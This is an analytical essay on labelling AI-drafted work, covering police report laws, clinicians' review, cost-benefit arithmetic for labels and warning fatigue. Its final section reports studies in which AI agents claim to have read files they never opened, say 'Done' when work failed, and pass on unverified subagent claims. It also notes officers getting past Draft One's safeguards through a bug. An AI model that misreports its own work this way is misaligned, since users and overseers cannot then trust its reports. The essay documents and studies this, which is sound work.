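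Officers do notice some errors. Police in Lafayette spent seven months testing Form One, a related Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. Some officers complained that it got names and number plates wrong, according to emails that *Forbes* obtained and Techdirt quotes. One said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon described the test as early access to an unfinished tool. Frequent errors in a short form may keep people more alert than occasional errors in a fluent narrative, which would also fit the doctors' results.

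Supervisors usually read a police report after the officer signs it, and they might catch what the officer missed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a study by Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, assessed a set of 80 reports. The AI tool Draft One had drafted 20 of them. The officers were no better than a coin flip at telling which ones, so a supervisor who wants to read AI-drafted reports more closely needs a label to find them.

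They did rate the AI-drafted reports as less accurate, by enough to move an average report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. That suggests they sensed something wrong without knowing its source. But the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and accuracy was one of five qualities they rated. If the five ratings were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one falling below the usual 5% threshold would be about 23%. The ratings also measured how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the footage.

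Some prosecutors have decided not to rely on the officers' review. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it wouldn't accept any narratives written with AI assistance.

### Keeping the first draft

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, making California the first state to require police to disclose AI-written reports, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under the law, now California's *Penal Code section 13663*, police must prominently disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the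 AI used.

This is almost the opposite of California's rule for doctors, which removes the AI notice once a doctor has reviewed the text. An officer's report must keep the notice and also carry a signature. The stricter rule makes sense for a document that a defence lawyer may want to challenge, and it lets readers see where the text came from even after an officer has signed it.

An auditor could compare the first draft with the footage, list its errors and see which ones remained in the signed report. That would give a catch rate for real work, which neither the planted errors nor the signature can provide. The first draft would also help show who introduced a mistake. EFF had worried that an officer could blame the AI for a false statement, which is harder to do if the statement isn't in the original draft.

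The record has gaps, however. The bill first introduced in the California Legislature (2025) would have required every draft to be kept, but the final law requires only the first. Axon's guide announced a feature for December 2025 that stores the AI's original text but none of the officer's edited versions. Auditors can therefore compare the first draft with the final report, but they can't see whether an officer removed a correct detail and later restored it. According to EFF, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, so the public may see none of this record.

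Programmers already keep this kind of record. A coding agent, an AI system that edits a project's files, can submit its work as a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready. The project's history normally preserves the agent's first version and the later changes, so the team can see what its reviewers altered even without a law like California's.

GitHub's rule about Copilot's code can bring in a second person to approve it, but that person can approve with one click without reading all the code. The history isn't a reliable measure of care either, since a reviewer who approves a change in two minutes may have read five simple lines properly or skipped 500 difficult ones. Code has an advantage over police reports and letters to patients because automated tests can find some errors even when the reviewer is tired. Tests written by the agent that wrote the code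 are a weaker safeguard, since they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

### Who is responsible for an unchecked error?

A signature may have more effect if the signer has something to lose. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer received misleading information from the airline's website chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the site. In effect, the airline had to make sure the chatbot was right, and the customer didn't have to check its answer against another page.

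Courts in several jurisdictions have also sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-written documents with invented citations. They treated the lawyers' failure to check the documents as a professional failure and didn't accept the tool's error as an excuse. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility in such cases seems to depend on how people checked the output, not only on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

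So a finance director who signed the parks memo probably couldn't escape blame by pointing to a line saying that AI can make mistakes. A more specific label, such as "mowing price not checked against the contract", might make matters worse, because it would show that the director signed knowing the price was unchecked. These cases don't settle how a court would treat such a label, but the risk of blame might encourage people to do the missing check before signing.

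Liability works best when someone is likely to discover the error. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a strong incentive to. A patient who receives outdated vaccination advice may never learn that it was wrong, and neither may the doctor.

### Comparing a word, an edit, a lock and a record

| Mechanism | How someone can satisfy it without finding the error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
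| A word on the screen | Read past it | Doctors who knew they were reviewing AI drafts missed about two thirds of serious errors |
| A required edit | Change something else | At least four of 20 doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in |
| A locked step | Delete the blank, remove the squirrels or type a name | Officers got past Draft One's safeguards through a bug at least three times, and some departments turned optional ones off |
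| A kept record | It doesn't require the reader to do anything | Palm Beach could find over 3,000 AI-drafted reports, while Lafayette couldn't list any |

Nobody seems to have compared these mechanisms on the same work, so we can't rank them. The doctors' edits were voluntary, for instance, and requiring everyone to edit might have different effects. The lock has the most room for improvement, since its value depends on what the person must do to open it. Removing a squirrel requires only a glance at the draft. To enter the mowing price from the contract, the director has to open the contract, and the software can then compare the two numbers. That works only for facts with a known source, so it couldn't make a doctor notice that a stomach bug was really diabetic ketoacidosis.

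A police department in California could now test some of this. It could turn on the planted errors in randomly chosen weeks, then have someone compare a sample of first drafts and signed reports with the footage. If officers normally catch a third of serious errors, as the doctors did, the department would need very roughly 130 such errors under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to a half. If there were one serious error in every five drafts, the test would need about 1,300 drafts in total, and more if some officers are much more careful than others. Palm Beach produced more than twice that many in four months. Departments outside California would first have to turn on Axon's setting for keeping the original drafts, which is off by default.

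## When is a draft label worth its cost?

A label that raised the share of errors readers catch from a third to a half might still not be worth printing on every document, because readers would also spend time rechecking documents without errors. Whether a label is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a serious mistake and how much extra checking it causes.

### A rule for a single output

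Let p be the chance that an output contains a serious error, and L the loss if someone uses it uncorrected. Let d0 be the catch rate without a label and d1 the catch rate with one. Finally, let c be the cost of the extra checking, which the reader pays whether or not there is an error to find. A label is worth adding when:

p × L × (d1 − d0) > c

The left side is the average loss that the label prevents. Suppose a wrong figure takes the town 500 minutes of corrections and meetings to fix. Readers catch 40% of errors without a label and 60% with one, and the label adds 5 minutes of checking. The label then prevents an average loss of p × 500 × 0.2, or 100p minutes. This exceeds the 5 minutes of checking when p is above 5%.

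All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured all the terms for a workplace assistant. Still, changing the numbers shows how much the result depends on the kind of label.

| Label on the memo | Catch rate without and with it | Extra checking | Worth adding when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft" on the cover, which readers mostly ignore | 40%, 45% | 5 minutes | 20% |
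| The label in the example above | 40%, 60% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| "Mowing price not compared with the contract", with a link to the page | 40%, 90% | 1 minute | 0.4% |

If these guesses are anywhere near right, better wording could matter more than a better estimate of p. Some marks wouldn't be worth adding at any value of p. For example, the red highlights on single words seemed to make people accept wrong medical answers more often, which would put d1 below d0.

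The cost c should also include any harm a label does to sound work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an authorship label on a representative sample of British adults and found that it made content seem less accurate, although some earlier experiments had found no such effect. Suppose a draft label led the director to drop a correct table from the budget one time in a hundred, at a loss of 500 minutes. That would add about 5 minutes to the average cost of a label and double the threshold to roughly 10%.

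### Trust in the unlabelled work

A label can also change how people read unlabelled outputs. Suppose the parks department produces 100 outputs, of which 20 have a 10% chance of a serious error and 80 have a 2% chance. Labelling the 20 leads to 100 minutes of checking but prevents an average loss of 200 minutes, so the department saves a net 100 minutes.

If readers then trust the other 80 more and their catch rate on those falls from 40% to 30%, the department loses 80 of those minutes. If the rate falls to 25%, the department loses 120 minutes and would have done better without labels.

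However, readers who check unlabelled outputs less carefully also save time. If they spent half a minute less on each one, they would save 40 minutes, turning that 20-minute net loss into a 20-minute gain. A label is partly meant to move attention from safer work to riskier work, but readers may end up checking the unlabelled work too little.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of shift with news headlines. In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, but the average for that group's untagged false headlines rose to 0.229.

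Those effects are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. The second study put a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture and asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw the stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and another also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true ones.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
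|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamp made people much less willing to share the headlines that had it, and somewhat more willing to share false headlines that didn't. The instructions had explained that an unstamped headline might be true or unchecked, but 38.3% of people in the "FALSE"-only group said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones.

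Some extra trust in unstamped headlines was justified. Each person in that group saw 16 true headlines and 16 false ones, 12 of them stamped. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for headlines overall. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational". Some extra trust is also justified in the parks department's unlabelled outputs, which have a 2% chance of error, compared with 3.6% for all 100 outputs. The harm comes from the errors that the labels missed, which now look safer.

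Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase belief in false news overall if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of false headlines. Coverage that low is plausible. LeeYouk cites an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes experts had identified in the sample. The parks department's labels cover a larger share of errors, since its 20 labelled outputs contain 2 of the 3.6 errors it can expect. The department can still end up worse off because its readers spend time checking each labelled output.

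The effect also appeared in the experiment with AI-generated images mentioned earlier, although its labels made no claim about truth. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge 24 social media posts, half of them true and half illustrated with AI-generated images. People rejected false claims with AI images only slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9%) than when they weren't (82.1%). The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs and to doubt true claims with AI images.

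Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People seem to have used them as a shortcut, rather than thinking harder about every post as Höltervennhoff and colleagues had hoped. People in a third group also relied on the labels, though some were wrong or missing.

This spillover doesn't always occur. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, AI labels on headlines had no such effect on the unlabelled ones. Office readers may behave differently from people judging strangers' posts, since errors in a budget affect the finance director who reads it. Nobody seems to have measured whether a draft label on one memo changes how carefully people check the next.

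### Labels that readers stop noticing

At the 5% threshold, 19 out of 20 labels would be on work with no serious error. An "unchecked" label on a correct figure is still accurate, but a director who has checked 19 figures and found them all correct may not check the twentieth.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports this kind of decline over three weeks. The researchers asked people to download and rate three phone apps every weekday, and a warning listed the permissions each app requested. About a third of the warnings included a risky permission, and the safe response to those was to cancel the installation. The analysis covers 102 people, who saw an average of just under five warnings a day.

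The share of people who responded safely fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its appearance kept changing. Responses also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

Ignoring a warning did no harm in this experiment, so some people may have sensibly concluded that the risks weren't real. Vance and colleagues still think habituation was a key factor, because varying the warnings' appearance helped even though the risks stayed the same. If a draft label's effect shrank in the same proportion, from 20 percentage points to about 13, the threshold for using it would rise from 5% to about 8%. This assumes readers still spend 5 minutes on each label, but those who ignore a label save that time.

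Evidence from clinics suggests that the number of warnings matters more than how long people have been seeing them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 clinicians in and around New York responded to almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient.

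But responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The study was observational, and clinicians often have good reasons to override a reminder, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean worse care. If the 30% figure did apply to labels in a memo, adding three labels on less important things would cut the response to each label, including the one on the mowing price, by about two thirds.

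Readers may also get used to AI output itself, which would lower the catch rate even without labels. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have grown careless, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which code they could safely approve. Their comments didn't become shorter or less specific, which is some evidence against simple carelessness.

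### Spending a limited checking budget

The rule for a single output assumes that the reader has time to act on every label. A director with ten minutes has to choose, and the best use of that time is to start with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute. This means dividing p × L × (d1 − d0) by c. Here is how the doubtful parts of the parks memo might compare, again with invented numbers:

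| Part of the memo | p | L (minutes) | Rise in catch rate | Checking time (minutes) | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing section on repairs | 100% | 300 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Mowing price | 10% | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Fuel cost | 5% | 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Reason for the overtime | 50% | 500 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.8 |

The director can deal with the first three in nine minutes. The reason given for the overtime is five times as likely to be wrong as the mowing price, but checking it against the staff rotas would take half an hour and probably wouldn't settle it. The check would prevent an average loss of only 25 minutes, so it wouldn't be worth making even with unlimited time. It would be better to delete the guess.

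Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiplied the estimated risk that an answer was wrong by how easily someone could fix it and how much the error mattered, then divided by the cost of review. Their test set had 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and a reviewer could check only 144.

Ranking the answers by risk alone and ranking them by this formula both showed the reviewer about 40% of the wrong answers. But the available evidence contained a definite correction for only about 43 of those under the risk ranking, compared with about 102 under the formula. The risk ranking left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and the formula left 71.6%.

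The formula also had a serious drawback. It favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding. When errors were weighted by severity, it left more of the damage unreviewed than the risk ranking did. A director who followed such a list might correct every price without checking whether the memo's argument makes sense.

The experiment involved no human reviewers. Park and colleagues also chose the scores for ease of repair themselves, and the advantage disappeared when they raised those scores by a fixed amount. The result supports the idea that the riskiest item isn't necessarily the one most worth checking, but it doesn't show how much time an office would save.

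For some work, such as medical decisions, it is hard to express the loss in minutes. An organisation can instead decide how reliable the work has to be and look for the way to achieve that with the least work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 750 audits of patient records, in which AI agents answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its audits and the second only 29.6%.

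The agents' accuracy can't explain a gap that large. Presumably the second agent's wrong answers were easier to pick out for review. Draft labels also depend on picking out wrong answers, so a slightly less accurate assistant could be cheaper to use if it placed its labels better.

### Objections to labelling

A label can become an excuse for poor work, because a developer that can print "unchecked" on a memo has less reason to make the assistant check anything. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) similarly criticizes small-print disclaimers, saying they treat fallibility as "a surface problem to be papered over".

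In the example, a small rise in the error rate would cancel the label's benefit. The department loses an average of 30 minutes to missed errors on an unlabelled output with a 10% chance of error. With a label, it loses 25 minutes, including the time spent checking. If the label led the developer to tolerate more errors, that 5-minute saving would disappear once the chance of error reached 12.5%. Anyone who introduces labels should therefore keep measuring how often the labelled work is wrong.

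A related objection is that the assistant could often do the check itself. Suppose it can open the mowing contract in one minute and would catch 90% of wrong prices. The average time lost then falls to about 4 minutes, far below the 25 minutes with a label. The remaining 1% chance of error is also too low to justify the ordinary label.

This objection seems right wherever the assistant has access to the evidence. A label that links to the contract page makes little sense if the assistant could have read the page. Labels are for what the assistant can't settle by checking, such as a contract in a locked filing cabinet, a price that depends on a negotiation in March, or a decision that only the director can make.

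Labels may also shift blame to the user. The developer can add one with almost no effort, while the reader has to do the checking and the town bears the consequences of any error that gets through. A developer that mainly wants to avoid complaints will therefore label too much. Courts may not accept the label as an excuse, but the director has still lost the afternoon. Counting the reader's time in c partly addresses this. A buyer could also ask the developer how often labelled passages turn out to be wrong, since a label that is almost never followed by an error mostly protects the company.

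Labels can also annoy users. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown during chatbot conversations, notes that interruptions can increase stress and effort. If the annoyance of each label were as bad as losing 2 minutes, the threshold in the example would rise from 5% to 7%.

But people don't resent every interruption. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One of them wished for an alert, which didn't exist, when all of a patient's blood tests were back. A note about the mowing price would probably be more welcome when the director is about to sign than when the head of parks is still typing.

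*Safety Nudges* recommends putting consequential concerns first, limiting repeated warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. User control carries a risk, since some police departments turned off the optional safeguards on their AI-written reports. Another option is to rank warnings in tiers by severity, which hospitals have shown is feasible, but only in single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

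### Label everything, label some, or mark what was checked?

For the department's 100 outputs, the example gives these results compared with using no labels:

| Policy | How readers respond | Minutes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Label all 100 | They respond to every label | −140 |
| Label all 100 | They ignore the labels | 0 |
| Label the riskiest 20 | They read the other 80 as before | +100 |
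| Label the riskiest 20 | Their catch rate on the other 80 falls to 30% | +20 |
| Label the riskiest 20 | Their catch rate on the other 80 falls to 25% | −20 |

If every output is labelled, a missing label can't give false reassurance. But people who take the labels seriously will waste time on the 80 safer outputs, and they probably won't take them seriously for long. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Labels seem to have much effect only when some of the work is unlabelled.

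Selective labelling can do better, but the last two rows show that the gain is easily lost. It also needs a reasonable estimate of p for each output, which is hard to get.

The alternative is to mark the work that someone has checked. In the headline experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps removed the false reassurance, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps. The proportion of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. The drawback was that people also became less willing to share true headlines without a stamp, so sound work that nobody has had time to check might get less credit than it deserves.

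Unlike a draft label, a "checked" mark is worth using when the chance of error, p, is low, because its benefit is the time it saves the reader. Suppose the mark saves 3 minutes and lowers the catch rate from 40% to 10%. It then adds an average loss of p × 500 × 0.3, or 150p minutes, which is less than 3 minutes only when p is below 2%. The mowing price would qualify after the assistant had compared it with the contract, since its chance of error would then be 1%. The 80 safer outputs, at 2%, would only break even.

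False "checked" marks could do a lot of damage. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust AI output that contains references, even when the references are irrelevant or invented. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* found that Copilot's false footnotes looked as plausible as the errors in its main text. If a model can simply write "checked" after a price, the word may be no more reliable than the price. A mark from a named person, or from software that has compared the price with its source, would be safer.

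Using the numbers here, an assistant with both kinds of mark would put a draft label on work with a chance of error above 5% and a "checked" mark on work with a chance below 2%. Work in between would have no mark, so readers would know that nobody had checked it. In the parks memo, one line above the tables could replace seventy-eight separate marks: "All figures match the audited accounts except mowing and fuel, which nobody has checked."

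## Do AI assistants say what they have left undone or unchecked?

A model that labels its own work as a draft has to report what it left undone or unchecked, such as a contract it never opened. Developers ask their models to be honest about these gaps, but on long tasks the models often aren't.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should not, by default, mislead people, either with false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. It should also be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising. If it can't carry out an instruction, it should say so and then attempt the rest. When there is a lot to disclose, it should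 summarise the key points first and offer the details on request.

A finance director would be surprised to learn that nobody had opened the mowing contract, so these rules require the assistant to mention it. The missing section on playground repairs is a harder case because, if the assistant lost track of the line about Marta, it didn't deliberately withhold anything and can't be forthright about something it hasn't noticed.

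OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The case for expressing it is stronger when the uncertainty is greater or the consequences are more serious. This is close to the rule for draft labels, except that it leaves out the time the reader spends checking. OpenAI accounts for the drawback of needless hedging in a separate ranking of outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

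When an assistant should hedge depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, as well as on their ranking. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The assistant should then answer confidently if its chance of being right is above 50% and give no answer if it is below that, so it would never have a reason to hedge. If a confident wrong answer scored −6 instead, hedging would be best between 50% and 87.5%. The assistant therefore needs some idea of how much damage a wrong mowing price would do.

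OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

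OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. The company uses 596 prompts to test compliance, but notes that they focus on simple, everyday situations. A model could do well on those and still write a misleading report after a task involving hundreds of files.

### Comparing reports with the record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review large sets of files, then compared each agent's report on its own work with the record of its actions. They looked for overclaims, which are statements in the report that the record contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. Identifying an overclaim doesn't require judging the agent's intentions or the quality of its conclusions.

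The OverclaimBench test has five tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan. Each set of files is small enough for any of the eight commercial models to process at once. The instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to mention it.

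To measure coverage, software identified the lines that appeared in only one file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, whether the agent opened the file or found the line through a search. Files read by subagents, helper agents started by the main agent, also counted. This standard is very lenient. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines, and the run counted as complete because it had touched every file.

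Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into three groups: admissions, where the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything; omissions, where it did not mention the gap; and overclaims, where it explicitly claimed a full review.

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agents touched every file in 32.1% of them. In the 774 incomplete runs, the agents admitted the work was incomplete 19.6% of the time, failed to mention it 27.5% of the time and overclaimed 52.8% of the time, so 80.4% of their reports were misleading.

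| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
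| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both misled users in about 76% of these runs, though Grok-4.6 would rank as by far the most honest model on false statements alone.

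An assistant's report can be accurate and still leave out what it didn't check. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Reports can also be plainly false, as when a Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened a single proof and claimed to have read all 240 in full.

The better admissions of unchecked work would make good draft labels. A Claude Opus 5 agent listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and described 113 others it had not read as the "main gap in what I'm telling you", so a mathematician checking the work could start with those.

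The sorting relied on a Claude model's judgement, so Smyth and colleagues had it repeat each verdict eight times. The verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an overclaim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The model could still be consistently wrong, but the list of untouched files came directly from the record.

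### What can a reader infer from the report?

If every agent that touched all the files also claimed a full review, OverclaimBench would contain 775 such claims, of which 366 (47%) would be true. The share would be lower if some of those agents made no such claim. So even by this lenient standard, a claim of full coverage was slightly more likely to be false than true.

The absence of an admission was even less informative. Of the 988 reports that admitted no gap, 37% followed a complete review, compared with 32% of all reports. Users of official statistics can treat figures that have no code as checked, but readers who treated these agents' unmarked reports the same way would have been wrong about most of them.

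The untouched files mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task. The billing service, for example, stored full card numbers. In the backlog, a nightly backup kept reporting success although it had been failing for weeks.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
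| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap gave their readers a warning but missed even more, at least partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. About 78% of all missed defects, calculated from the published counts, came in runs where the agent admitted no gap.

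Agents also miss defects in files they have opened. Even when they had seen all the relevant lines, they reported only 83.2% of the defects. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model one of the faulty proofs on its own. In some runs it certified the proof, claiming to have checked it line by line, but its summary replaced the faulty step with the correct version. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the proof as written.

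A "checked" mark could be wrong even if the assistant opened the source. For example, an assistant could open a mowing contract, report the price it expected to find instead of the one stated, and mark the figure as checked. The list of opened files would appear to support the mark.

### Do more agents help?

An agent with too much to read can split the reading among subagents. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents in half the runs and barred them from doing so in the other half.

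| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews (calculated) | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the fourth row and conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. That fairly describes what agents do when a review is incomplete. But users don't know in advance which reviews are incomplete, and with subagents they would have received about a third fewer misleading reports.

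The assistant may also be unaware of some of the remaining gaps. If a subagent skips three files and reports that it has finished, the main agent may pass on the claim without knowing that it is false. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Opus 5, a document describing how the company tested the model, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

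The rates in OverclaimBench probably don't apply to ordinary office tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence across them because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. An assistant reading two pages of notes and one contract has much less reason to skip anything. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

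### Work reports from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied less artificial tasks. They took 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents working on public software projects. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier actions. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that it was false or went beyond what the records supported. Of these, 100 contained two or more such claims. Unfaithful claims are a broader category than overclaims, because an agent can go beyond its evidence without contradicting it.

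Most individual claims were faithful, though. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector for unfaithful claims and tested it on 2,356 claims from these reports. The detector's published accuracy figures imply that about one in five of those claims was unfaithful. Programmers would lose a lot of correct information by ignoring the reports, but they would often accept something false if they trusted every claim in them.

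The 37.24% figure describes this sample, and Yang and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate for coding agents in general. The programmers were early adopters who had agreed to share their logs, and sessions they abandoned may be missing. Yang and colleagues also didn't count a claim as unfaithful if the records were inconclusive, which would make the figure too low.

Yang and colleagues examined a different set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. A programmer had challenged each claim, and the agent had conceded that it was wrong or unsupported.

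| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place, so the pull request never received them |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of missing sound, although no test had isolated it |
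| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They may overstate how common the first kind is, since a programmer who tries the software will quickly notice that it doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation of a bug.

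Agents had often done real work in these cases. Before the agent reported "Done", its changes had passed 225 tests, but the tests could not show whether the changes had reached the pull request.

Yang and colleagues suggest wording that reports both what the agent accomplished and what remains open. One agent had tested a plug-in for the program OpenCode using a simulated connection, and assured the user that it would start normally. It froze on the next attempt. Their corrected version of the agent's report gives the result of the simulated test and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The added sentence is a draft label for unchecked work, and the agent had all the information it needed to write it.

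Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded time, with medians of three turns and 5.6 minutes. The slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times cover the agent's responses and tool use but not the programmer's own effort, and some of the work would have been needed anyway because the software was still unfinished.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages during these disputes, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Some of them were presumably annoyed at broken software rather than at the assistant's report. These figures also leave out false claims that nobody challenged, which may do more damage because later work builds on them.

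### Why would a model claim work it hasn't done?

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt found that AI models often skipped parts of a task, typically the harder ones, and then reported success. He based this mostly on long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He suggests the cause is "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

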